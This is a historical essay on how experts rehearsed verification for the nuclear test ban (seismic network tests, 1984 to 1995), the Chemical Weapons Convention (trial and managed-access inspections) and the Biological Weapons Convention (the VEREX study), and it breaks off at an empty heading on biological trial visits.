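Governments had first tried to settle the matter at a single conference in Geneva in July 1958. Experts from eight countries outlined a network of about 170 "control posts", which nobody built. The experts expected it to identify about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to check the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100 (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*).

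After another expert meeting in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, the Geneva disarmament conference adopted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would study how countries could cooperate in detecting and identifying seismic events. Scientists from both Cold War alliances and from non-aligned countries such as India and Egypt took part. The conference began negotiating a treaty only in 1994, and the group held its last session in August 1996.

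The expert group's rules help explain why governments let it continue for so long. According to North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, every report, procedure and data format needed unanimous agreement, so any government could block a step it disliked. Each country paid for its own part. The experts also limited themselves to collecting and exchanging data and did not address compliance. As late as 1991 they had not studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes in their own data, although they considered the topic crucial for states monitoring a ban. A government could therefore take part without committing itself to a treaty. The United States also had a separate reason to pay for seismology, because it wanted good recordings of Soviet tests. It had financed a large group of seismometers in southern Norway for that purpose since 1968.

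The need for consensus also slowed the work. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the Norwegian institute that ran those seismometers, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move only in small steps until Gorbachev came to power. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence.

### Locating an event

Waves from an earthquake or explosion reach different stations at different times. Seismologists know roughly how fast the waves travel, so they can work out from the arrival times where and when the event happened. They first have to decide which arrivals belong to the same event. This step, called association, is difficult when waves from several events overlap.

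The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty observatories that would send two kinds of data to international centres. Level I data were measurements an analyst took from the recording, such as a wave's arrival time, amplitude and frequency. Level II data were mainly the recorded waveforms, which took up far more space, so stations would send them only on request.

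Stations also differ in how faint a signal they can detect. An array is a set of seismometers spread over an area. A computer shifts their recordings in time and adds them, which strengthens a wave from a chosen direction relative to the background noise, because the noise differs between instruments. In 1985 NORSAR opened NORESS, a compact array of 25 seismometers within a few kilometres of one another. Three years later the Soviet Union set off an explosion of only 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan, roughly 4,000 kilometres away. Ringdal and colleagues know of only two stations outside the Soviet Union that automatically detected and reported it, both of them Norwegian arrays.

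### 1984: measurements by telex

The first full test ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984, with 75 stations in 37 countries. Participants exchanged only Level I measurements, which analysts read off the seismograms. National centres sent them over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network for weather reports, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, used them to locate events.

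The test gave the group useful experience but showed the need for better equipment and more standardized practices. The centre received only measurements, so if an analyst misread an arrival time, there was no recording to check it against.

The Soviet Union had been reluctant to exchange waveforms routinely. In July 1986 its ambassador in Geneva, Victor Israelyan, said that digital recording and better communications would now make such an exchange much more effective. After years of staying away, Soviet experts began to attend technical workshops outside Geneva. In May 1987 Viktor Mikhailov, who would lead the Soviet technical team in Nevada the following year, visited NORSAR and was heard to call the NORESS array "amazing". The same year the group agreed to hold a larger test that would include waveforms.

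### 1991: waveforms and four data centres

The second test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and used 42 consecutive days of data from 60 stations, 12 of them arrays, in 34 countries. Four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area, all analysed the data and took turns merging the results into a final bulletin, which listed events with their locations and magnitudes.

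The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) described a test that worked on the whole but had many faults. The centres received about 65,000 wave arrivals and more than 80,000 waveform segments. Fewer than 2 percent of messages had format errors, but about a fifth of the arrivals came in after the deadline, and the centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. For more than half of the arrivals, the centres could not find a matching event. Final bulletins generally appeared a day or two behind the seven-day schedule, and a few were at least fifteen days late. The weather network handled large files poorly.

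The most awkward result was the disagreement between the centres. Only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins were found by all four centres, and about 60 percent were found by at least three. If the same network can yield four different lists, a government accused on the basis of one list can point to another. Reconciling the lists also took a lot of work, and North and Stead, who worked for the company that ran the American centre, report that the experience led to a preference for a single centre.

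The stations were also unevenly spread, with about half in and around Europe and few in Africa or South America. As a result, the bulletins included many European quarry blasts and mine collapses. Larger earthquakes, which should line up along tectonic plate boundaries, appeared scattered around them.

### 1995: a single centre running every day

The third test was a rehearsal of the whole system. It was designed to have about 50 primary stations sending waveforms continuously to one centre, and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations sending theirs on request. The United States hosted and funded the centre in Arlington, which had some 50 full-time staff and cost about 30 million dollars a year. Daily operation began on 1 January 1995, while negotiators in Geneva were working on the treaty, and continued until February 2000.

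| Test | Stations and countries | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Measurements | 3 |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Measurements and pieces of waveform | 4 |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | 127 stations in 45 countries (January 1996) | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request | 1 |

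The centre aimed to issue a checked bulletin within 48 hours. It missed a week of bulletins in May 1995 because of a database failure, the only gap in more than five years. When winter storms shut down the Washington area in January 1996, the bulletin still came out on schedule. Altogether the bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day.

The centre also had to change how it matched arrivals to events. Older programs started from a guessed location and searched for arrivals that fitted it. After a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the Kuril Islands in October 1994, the centre's program could not handle the load. In March 1996 the centre replaced it with one based on generalized beamforming, a method from NORSAR. The new program covers the Earth with a grid of points. For each point and moment, it calculates when waves would reach each station and counts the stations that recorded an arrival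 at about that time. If the count is high enough, it declares an event.

Analysts still had to check the software's results. They rejected about half of the events it proposed and added about a tenth of those in the final bulletin themselves. In May 1996 the centre had two teams analyse the same data independently, and their lists differed mainly in events so weak that the network could barely detect them. This was a much better result than in 1991, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from differences in method and incomplete data.

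Recruiting countries was harder than building the software. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reported that participation had taken much longer to build up than expected and that some countries joined only with technical or financial help from others. In January 1996 the test had 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, compared with the planned 58 and 93.

### Detection thresholds and location errors

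Seismologists measure how much a network misses by comparing its bulletin with a reference list, such as one from an agency that collects data from more stations over a longer time. They group the events on the reference list by magnitude and calculate the share of each group that also appears in the network's bulletin. The network's detection threshold is the magnitude at which that share reaches 90 percent.

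Using data from the first 18 months of the test, evaluators put the threshold at about magnitude 3.5 in north-western Europe and parts of North America, Central Asia and Australia. It was about 4.0 in most of the rest of the northern hemisphere and between 4.2 and 4.6 in parts of the southern hemisphere, with the highest values in remote oceans. Under the formula for Novaya Zemlya, magnitude 3.5 corresponds to about 0.1 kilotons, magnitude 4.0 to a little under 0.5 and magnitude 4.6 to nearly 3. These conversions are rough and assume that nobody has tried to muffle the explosion.

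A threshold of this kind is the smallest event a network would probably detect. NORSAR's scientists also calculated the largest event that could have occurred at a given site without showing up in the recordings. For a known test site, this lets an analyst state, hour by hour, how large an explosion could have gone unnoticed. Ringdal and colleagues judge that the technique could improve monitoring of Novaya Zemlya by about an order of magnitude.

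Location errors matter because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 18 kilometres. If the estimated location is too far off, inspectors will search the wrong place. The evaluators expressed the error as the area of a circle that would contain the true location with 90 percent confidence. For events of magnitude 4 to 4.5, it was close to 1,000 square kilometres in northern Europe, but the worldwide average was about 8,000, equivalent to a radius of 50 kilometres.

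Part of the error came from the models of wave speed. Rock differs from region to region, so waves arrive earlier or later than a global model predicts, and the estimated location shifts. As with the yield estimates for Soviet tests, extra recordings along the same paths would not remove this systematic error. Seismologists had to calibrate the network with events whose locations they knew. The evaluators expected the finished network, once fully calibrated, to have a threshold of magnitude 4 and a location error of about 1,000 square kilometres everywhere except in remote ocean areas. This forecast relied on computer models for regions where the test had few stations. NORSAR led international workshops on the calibration for five years from 1999.

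There is also outside evidence that the network was useful. The US Geological Survey began adding the centre's readings to its own earthquake catalogue in 1995, and the number of events with a measured magnitude rose sharply.

### From the test to the treaty

The negotiators adopted much of the seismic design. The group presented its plan to them in March 1994, and they saw they could save money by transferring the data centre's concept and processing directly to the treaty's organisation. The treaty's International Monitoring System has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request, with a single International Data Centre in Vienna. Most of the primary stations came from the network that was already running.

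The negotiators asked the group for a list of auxiliary stations, which its planners prepared for a session in late 1995 (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer 1995, *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network*). The experts proposed 128 stations. Peter Marshall, the chairman of the negotiators' technical group, had reached agreement on 119 when China asked for an additional underwater listening station north of Norway. Russia would not accept it, and Norway's delegates suggested a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen instead, because island stations can pick up waves that have travelled through the ocean as sound. Jan Mayen is now on the treaty's list.

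The group's restraint about compliance also carried over into the treaty. The Vienna centre collects data, locates events and filters out those that look natural by agreed criteria, but it leaves verification, the judgment of whether an event was a nuclear explosion, to each member state. This suited governments that did not want an international body to accuse them, but it puts countries with few seismologists at a disadvantage.

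The negotiators also included three kinds of station that the group had not rehearsed: 60 infrasound stations, which record very low-pitched sound in the air; 11 hydroacoustic stations, which record sound in the oceans; and 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gas. Few countries had shared their knowledge of these methods, so the experts first had to agree on what each could do. A method could enter the treaty without a rehearsal, but the negotiators left out satellite and electromagnetic-pulse monitoring, where international experience was also limited and, for satellites, the cost was high.

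The Arlington centre also passed the software to the Vienna centre, which took over full operation on 20 February 2000. The Arlington centre continued to send new versions until 2002.

### What the network has detected

The network detected six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Their yields grew, so the early ones were harder to detect. The network also recorded Indian and Pakistani explosions in 1998, while the prototype centre was still producing the bulletins. In 2011 the network's radionuclide stations picked up material from the damaged reactors at Fukushima.

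Robert Floyd, head of the treaty organisation, says in NAN's *CTBTO calls for global commitment to end nuclear-ban testing* that the system can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. This agrees with the magnitude 4 threshold that the evaluators forecast in the 1990s.

A tester could try to hide an explosion behind an earthquake. In 1979 an explosion of less than one kiloton at the Kazakh test site came one minute after a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka. The usual filter on a Norwegian recording showed only the earthquake, but a higher-frequency filter showed the explosion clearly.

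Decoupling is a harder problem. If the tester sets off the explosion in a large underground cavity, much less energy enters the rock as seismic waves. Experiments in Sweden in 2000 and 2001 confirmed that the muffling works less well at high frequencies, so stations close enough to record those frequencies are better placed to detect a test. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret decoupled test in June 2020, an accusation China called "entirely unfounded". On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect such tests (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*). The treaty provides for on-site inspections to investigate such accusations, but until it enters into force the organisation can only practise them. It scheduled a large exercise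 in Namibia for October and November 2026.

By August 2026 the organisation had certified 309 of the 337 planned facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories). Repairs to a station in 2026 gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. On 5 October the organisation certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, the last one the United States had to provide. A team had brought in about eight tonnes of equipment by sea, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

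### Experts agreed, governments did not

The tests showed that dozens of countries could run a common system every day for years, and that scientists from rival states could agree on its rules. Ringdal and colleagues report that the 1995 test caused little controversy within the group. They attribute this partly to trust built up over the years and partly to the political climate, since by then many governments wanted a treaty. The tests did not produce that climate. The Soviet shift of 1986 came from a change of leadership, and the moratoria on nuclear testing in the early 1990s came with the end of the Cold War.

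The rehearsals also could not make a government want the ban. India had taken part in the group from its first session in 1976. In 1996 it objected that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and it rejected the rule for entry into force. Better seismology could not have met either objection. India then refused to have any monitoring stations on its territory listed, so the treaty marks the four entries intended for it as "to be determined". The General Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3.

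Taking part in the experts' work did not commit a state to ratifying the treaty. Seven of the nine states whose ratifications are still missing had contributed national research to the group by 1991: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and the United States, which had paid for the prototype data centre.

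## Mock inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention

Seismologists can monitor a nuclear test ban from thousands of kilometres away, but a chemical weapons plant gives off no such signal. *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (Moss, 2001) explained that satellites cannot tell such a plant from any other chemical factory. Purchases of the ingredients also prove little. Makers of inks and dyes use huge quantities of thiodiglycol, from which a chemist can easily produce mustard gas, and the plastics industry uses phosgene, a weapon of the First World War. Inspectors would have to go inside the plants to verify a ban.

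Once inside, inspectors had good means of detecting weapons production, because chemical agents are hard to clean off equipment. When Britain dismantled its experimental sarin plant at Nancekuke in Cornwall, the equipment still held traces of the nerve agent after about twenty years and two steam treatments. Finnish chemists organised tests in which laboratories in several countries analysed samples of soil, air, water, paint and concrete that had been spiked with chemical agents or their breakdown products, with unrelated substances added as a control. The laboratories missed none of the agents, although they reported a few that were not there.

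Governments and companies worried about what else the inspectors might learn. According to BP Chemicals, a new chemical process may give a company as little as six months' advantage over its competitors, so companies feared that rivals would use inspections for what Moss calls "fishing expeditions". Armed forces feared exposing secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The negotiators' main question was therefore whether any procedure would let foreign inspectors see enough of a site to judge it without seeing everything.

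The negotiators planned two kinds of inspection. Routine inspections are visits to sites that a state has declared, such as weapons stores or plants that make certain chemicals. Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to any site, declared or not, that another state suspects. The United Kingdom's *Chemical Weapons Convention Verification and Compliance* (February 1984) argued that the treaty needed both, because regular visits to declared sites would not necessarily reveal a violation.

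Later that year George Bush, then vice president, brought an American draft treaty to Geneva. It allowed challenge inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. According to *Still Rudderless*, Smithson's critical review of the convention's first two years, the proposal shocked other governments. Until then, arms control had relied on satellites and intelligence, and the two superpowers had not exchanged even a routine inspection.

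### Trials by seventeen governments

In 1987, after the Soviet Union had agreed to declare its weapons stocks and factories promptly, the talks turned to the civilian chemical industry. Nobody knew how many inspectors the treaty would need or how long they would have to stay. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found that these needs were the hardest to estimate without trial inspections at existing plants. In 1988 the Conference on Disarmament, the forty-nation body negotiating the treaty, urged governments to hold "national trial inspections", and seventeen did so. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a study for the US arms control agency, analysed more than 40 trials at military and civilian sites.

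The draft treaty sorted chemicals into lists called schedules by the risk they posed. Schedule 1 covered agents such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 consisted mostly of weapons ingredients that industry makes in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 of chemicals that it makes in bulk. Following a September 1988 working paper on trial inspections, West Germany held a trial on 9 February 1989 at a plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The German report (Conference on Disarmament, 1989) calls the exercise a "non-production inspection", meaning that the inspectors had to check that the plant was not making weapons. The site was a demanding choice because it was a multi-purpose plant, whose operators can switch the same equipment from one product to another.

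The Conference on Disarmament's *National trial inspections* (1989) summarised the first round that June, but governments continued to hold trials. Egypt reported one, and France a second. In 1990, governments from both Cold War alliances also practised challenge inspections. *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes West Germany's exercise, *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) describes East Germany's at a factory, and *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) describes Czechoslovakia's at a military site.

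Inspectors at a civilian plant would start with its records of production, storage and shipment, to check whether the chemicals had gone where the company said. But if a plant handles 5,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and its records are off by 1 percent, 50 tonnes are unaccounted for, and the negotiators reportedly regarded about one tonne of agent as militarily significant. Moss therefore thought the pattern of losses over time revealed more than any single gap. Samples from pipes, waste water or soil provide an independent check, since they can show that a plant has made a banned agent even if its records do not.

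Ross and colleagues used the trials to estimate how much work each kind of site would require.

| Kind of site | Estimated inspector-days on site |
|---|---|
| Weapons store | 50 in the first year, then 25 a year |
| Former weapons factory | 25 in the first year, then 10 to 15 a year |
| Plant making Schedule 2 chemicals | 25 a year |
| Small plant permitted to make Schedule 1 chemicals | 10 to 20 a year |

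Estimates of the inspection workload were very uncertain. For the same Schedule 2 plant, they ranged from three inspectors for three days to ten inspectors for five days, or from 9 to 50 inspector-days. Estimates of the number of such plants worldwide ranged from 70 to 200. If inspectors visited 200 plants once a year, they would need between 1,800 and 10,000 inspector-days. Ross and colleagues concluded that only an agreed procedure for each type of site could narrow the range. The trials did not fully produce these procedures. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who wrote about the drafting for a United Nations University book, recalled that negotiators thought it impractical to fix rigid rules for industry in the treaty, because the real problems would emerge only once inspections began.

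A more basic limitation of the trials was that all the inspectors were citizens of the country they were inspecting, so they needed no interpreters and their hosts had much less reason to fear them as spies.

### Industry as host and critic

The chemical industry had to open its plants for the civilian trials and would face inspections under the treaty. Companies broadly accepted a duty to help expose secret weapons production. The board of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, fully backed the treaty and said it would comply with all verification measures, provided that they protected confidential business information. This position made the association an important supporter of the treaty in the 1997 Senate fight. In parallel, American companies hosted Soviet visits under a US-Soviet memorandum signed in Wyoming in September 1989. The visits covered seven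 American sites, including an Akzo plant in West Virginia and a DuPont plant in New Jersey.

Industry's interests influenced which chemicals the treaty would restrict. The Soviet bloc proposed banning production of all methylphosphorus compounds, the chemical family on which nerve agents are based. Western governments rejected this because it would cripple legitimate production and end research on the whole class.

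Sweden suggested another way to close the gap. It wanted states to declare any large plant that used certain chemical processes, even if it made no scheduled chemicals, because it could easily switch to making weapons ingredients. Inspectors would visit plants at a state's request or at random. The final treaty kept routine visits to Schedule 2 plants but also allowed inspections of many factories making other organic chemicals. These factories accounted for 60 of the 132 industry inspections planned for 2003.

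Negotiators dealt with commercial secrecy partly through written rules. By 1991, the draft treaty contained an annex on confidentiality. A study published that year by IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, drew on the national trials to examine how inspectors could avoid leaking company information. At the first visit to a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors would also negotiate an agreement with the site on how to conduct later inspections.

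Engineers also helped to protect companies' secrets. An instrument that analyses a sample can identify every compound in it, which can reveal a good deal about the manufacturing process. Inspectors therefore adopted "blinded" software, which checks the sample against a restricted database and reports only whether chemicals relevant to the treaty are present. Industry's fears of leaks seem to have been largely unfounded. In 2002 the treaty organisation's confidentiality office received reports of three minor breaches of procedure, none of which had disclosed confidential information.

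### British practice inspections at sensitive sites

A chemical company can usually let inspectors into a plant once it trusts them with the results. A military base that holds secret weapons, codes or electronics is harder to open, because a trained visitor can learn a great deal just by looking. In 1986 Britain proposed a way around this, which became known as managed access. The host could keep some things closed if it satisfied the inspectors about them by other means.

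British officials then tried the idea at their own sites. In June 1989 the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave presented a paper in Geneva on the first results. He told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, no other country had yet carried out such trials at military facilities (Hansard 1989). By 1990 the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years. The defence minister Archie Hamilton said they were meant to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance and still protect its security, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard 1990).

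The British delegation published its analysis in July 1990 as *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. CBW Events' catalogue of documents, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, also lists a February 1991 report on two joint exercises with Germany and a June 1991 report on practice inspections at civilian chemical plants. The joint exercises partly answered the objection that national inspectors were checking their own side.

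Ross and colleagues report that the British divided their protective measures into routine ones, which would be enough for most sites, and exceptional ones, reserved for sites with particularly serious security concerns. The most useful exceptional measure was random selective access, in which the host opens only some buildings or rooms and the inspectors choose which. Because the host cannot know the choice in advance, it cannot safely hide anything in the rest.

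Random selection is much better at exposing a large programme than a single hidden store. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings and the inspectors may enter five, chosen at random. If four of the buildings contain evidence of a violation, the inspectors have a 72 percent chance of entering at least one of them. If only one does, the chance falls to 25 percent.

The British government concluded that the technique did much to relieve security concerns while letting inspectors decide, with high confidence, that a protected place had nothing to do with chemical weapons. But the government was assessing exercises at its own sites, where there were no violations to find. The trials showed that a compliant host could clear itself without giving away its secrets, but not how often inspectors would have caught a violator.

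The exercises also taught practical lessons, which John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented at a 2002 workshop in Washington. They appear in the workshop proceedings, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002). Walker's main point was that hosts who prepare carefully can allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He advised them never to guess at an answer and to use the paperwork that domestic regulations already required. Hosts could also be too helpful, and in some trials the inspectors became suspicious because they felt they were being led around.

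Inspectors had to decide early which parts of a site mattered most. Walker urged them to follow audit trails, look for anomalies and find evidence to corroborate what the host told them. He also warned them not to let their equipment dominate the inspection.

### Iraq, where the host resisted

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical weapons and accept inspections by a special commission, UNSCOM. Iraq did not want the inspectors there. UNSCOM's first head was Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat who had chaired the chemical weapons negotiations in Geneva.

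The commission's inspectors found about ten times as many weapons as Iraq had first declared. They could show from production records that Iraq had diverted chemicals from civilian to military use. Samples of air, soil and water taken some distance from a suspect plant could also provide evidence of banned production. According to Moss, these results convinced many sceptical analysts that inspectors could establish whether a state was making chemical weapons. Iraq had used plants that handled Schedule 3 and other ordinary organic chemicals, which supported Sweden's argument for looking beyond the lists of the most dangerous chemicals.

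The inspections in Iraq also had advantages that a treaty could not offer. Iraq had lost a war and was under Security Council orders, and the inspectors could use photographs from American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. A state that joined the convention voluntarily would not accept such terms. Later allegations that some American team members had been in contact with a US intelligence agency reinforced the fear of espionage that managed access was meant to calm.

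A conference paper on the war, republished by The Trench (2018), argues that improving US-Soviet relations had weakened the drive for a global ban by easing the two sides' worst fears about each other's arsenals, and that the war then gave the talks new urgency and pushed them to a conclusion.

### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

The United States moved a long way from its 1984 draft. Its negotiators had at one stage proposed that a panel of five states, always including the two superpowers, screen requests for challenge inspections. By 1991 the study for the American arms control agency listed "anytime, anywhere" inspections among the unresolved problems, because governments or companies might abuse them for espionage. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, had described the same difficulty in *Inspections on Request* (1990). He wrote that challenge inspections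 were originally conceived as dramatic measures of last resort, and that their scope was proving particularly hard to settle.

In May 1991 Bush, by then president, announced concessions to speed up the talks, but challenge inspections remained unresolved. In July the United States joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a version of these inspections that gave the host much more control over access. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) noted that September that the issue was still open. The negotiators concluded the text on 3 September 1992, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

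The final rules make it hard to stop a challenge inspection but give the host time and some control once it begins. A state sends its request to the treaty organisation, naming the site and its reasons for concern. The host has no right to refuse, and no state has a quota of inspections.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stopping the inspection | The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours, and needs three quarters of all its members |
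| Warning to the host | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| Entry to the requested site | No more than 108 hours after they arrive |
| Length of the inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

Blocking a request takes 31 votes, so members who abstain or stay away in effect count in favour of the inspection. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese international lawyer, concluded that an inspection will follow almost automatically once a state requests one.

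Some of the 108 hours go to negotiating the exact boundary of the site. Meanwhile the inspectors may record vehicles leaving it and take air, soil and waste samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. Inside, the Convention allows the host to use the British techniques of removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and granting random selective access. If the host protects something this way, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the object has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

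Asada calculated that a host would have up to about 120 hours between learning which site the inspectors wanted to see and letting them in. He cited experts who thought this delay acceptable because modern instruments can find traces in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. The evidence from Nancekuke supports this view, but only if the inspectors can reach the vessel. Finished munitions are a harder case because a violator could drive them away. The host has to monitor the exits until the inspectors take over, and Asada considered this monitoring worthless if the host is cheating.

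Britain had proposed managed access before its trial programme began. The trials showed, at working military sites, that a host could tolerate it, and they provided tested methods that drafters could put into a treaty. Moss thought that the political changes in the Soviet Union, which eased tensions between the superpowers, also had a critical influence on the outcome.

### Willing hosts and a procedure nobody used

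The trials were a better guide to routine inspections than to challenge inspections. By June 1999, two years after entry into force, inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, 120 of them at commercial plants. They met some friction that a team from the host country would probably not have met. At one early inspection in the United States, the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. According to Smithson, their hosts refused to lend them one or let them buy one nearby, because it would not have been officially approved equipment.

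The trials left several questions about real challenge inspections unanswered. The hosts had volunteered, had time to prepare and had no weapons programme to conceal, whereas a violator would use every hour of delay and every right it had in order to cover things up. The British results also came from sites with nothing to find, unlike the Finnish laboratory tests, which had included agents for the chemists to find.

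The exercises were also small, usually with about ten inspectors. The Washington workshop of 2002 therefore worked through a fictional case at a chemical complex of some 700 acres, where the organisation would need 30 inspectors. In the scenario, most seats on commercial flights to the country were already sold, and two airlines could each take only ten inspectors per flight.

In 1992 some people involved in the talks expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. By 2005, eight years after entry into force, no state had made one, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Tucker pointed to politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Some governments settled their doubts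 through the treaty's milder clarification procedures.

American law also weakened the principle that Bush had taken to Geneva. In 1998, Congress passed legislation to carry out the treaty that allowed the president to block challenge inspections and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that supporters of the convention feared other countries would copy these provisions. After attacks with sarin and chlorine in the Syrian civil war, the organisation set up special fact-finding missions. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that the organisation had handled earlier compliance problems well, but that the dispute over who was responsible for these attacks polarised its member states.

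## Expert study and trial visits for the Biological Weapons Convention

Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for tonnes of missing material, or for traces of nerve agent that survive years of cleaning. Both kinds of evidence are much weaker at biological sites. Between 1992 and 2001 governments studied the problem, tried out inspections at several sites and negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the protocol failed even though the published trials went well.

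### Why biology is hard to check

Bacteria multiply, so a state does not need to keep a large stock of them. A vial of a billion bacteria that divide every half hour would grow about a million-fold in ten hours, or 20 divisions, which is enough to fill a 1,000-litre fermenter at a billion cells per millilitre. Real production takes longer because the culture has to move through progressively larger vessels. But a government could still destroy its stock before an inspection and grow it again within days or weeks.

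The equipment needed to make biological weapons is dual-use, meaning that it also has permitted purposes. Vaccine makers, for example, use fermenters to grow organisms and freeze-dryers to preserve them. Even the organisms can be legal, since defence laboratories keep dangerous ones to develop vaccines and detectors. Finding anthrax therefore doesn't prove a violation, and an inspector has to judge whether the work makes sense for its stated purpose.

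In a 1995 negotiating paper, Britain dismissed simple "bean counting" of agents and equipment and argued that inspectors would have to judge whether what they learned was consistent and plausible. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) collects this paper and dozens of others from the negotiations. Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, strongly favoured inspections.

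### The VEREX study of 1992 and 1993

Iraq's biological weapons programme alarmed governments during the 1991 Gulf War and drew attention to the convention's lack of verification. In September 1991 the parties set up a group of government verification experts, known as VEREX, under the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth. It met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

According to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), the group's mandate was to identify and examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". It had to rate each measure on the information it would provide and on how well it could distinguish banned from permitted work and resolve doubts about compliance. It also had to rate each measure's equipment and staff needs, cost, legal problems, and effect on research, industry and commercial secrets. The experts had to adopt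 their report by consensus and had no mandate to propose a verification regime or set an adequacy standard.

The experts listed 21 measures, 12 of which inspectors or analysts could use without entering a site.

| Category | Measures |
|---|---|
| Off-site: information monitoring | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; information sharing between states; exchange visits |
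| Off-site: declarations | Regular, mandatory reports by each state |
| Off-site: remote sensing | Surveillance by satellite; by aircraft; from the ground |
| Off-site: inspections | Sampling near a site; observation; auditing of records |
| On-site: exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| On-site: inspections | Interviewing; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination of staff |
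| On-site: continuous monitoring | By instruments; by personnel |

The experts thought remote sensing by satellite or aircraft was unlikely to detect a violation, except perhaps at an open-air test site, because work with microbes has no distinctive outward signs. Optical instruments could not identify biological agents from a distance. Samples taken outside a site's fence might easily miss an agent or contain one from elsewhere, and the experts thought the risk of both false negatives and false positives might be very high.

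Reading scientific publications was cheap and unintrusive, but nobody was likely to publish banned work. The lack of a law against biological weapons would not show that a state was making them. No state was likely to declare a violation, but declarations could give analysts a baseline for comparison and could be useful if a state omitted a site that others knew about. When the experts recommended combinations of measures, they included declarations most often. Among the on-site measures, they most often chose parts of an inspection, such as interviews, audits and sampling.

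India, the Netherlands and Sweden had suggested two technical terms for the ratings, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that a measure will detect a violation when there is one, and specificity is the chance that it will not report a violation when there is none. The group adopted verbal ratings, but an example with invented numbers shows why it distrusted single measures. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 sites are making weapons, and that a measure has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. On average it will flag 1.6 of the 2 weapons sites and about 50 of the 998 others, so nearly all its reports of violations will be false.

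If inspectors act only when a second, independent measure of the same quality also flags a site, the number of innocent sites flagged drops from 50 to 2.5, but the chance of catching a guilty site also drops, from 80 to 64 percent. The group assessed five sample combinations, among them declarations with information sharing and visual inspection, and found the same kind of trade-off. Some combinations improved on the measures used alone, but they could not remove every limitation and in some cases made them worse.

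The experts agreed that no single measure could show conclusively whether a state was complying, but that some measures would help strengthen the convention and that combinations of off-site and on-site measures could provide useful information. They recorded concerns about cost, the difficulty of identifying agents and the protection of company secrets. Many of the measures would require agreed lists of agents and quantities, which the experts found difficult to draw up. Supporters of verification could cite the report as a technical basis for negotiations, and sceptics could cite it as evidence that biology could not be checked with confidence.

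### Trial visits to vaccine plants and laboratories

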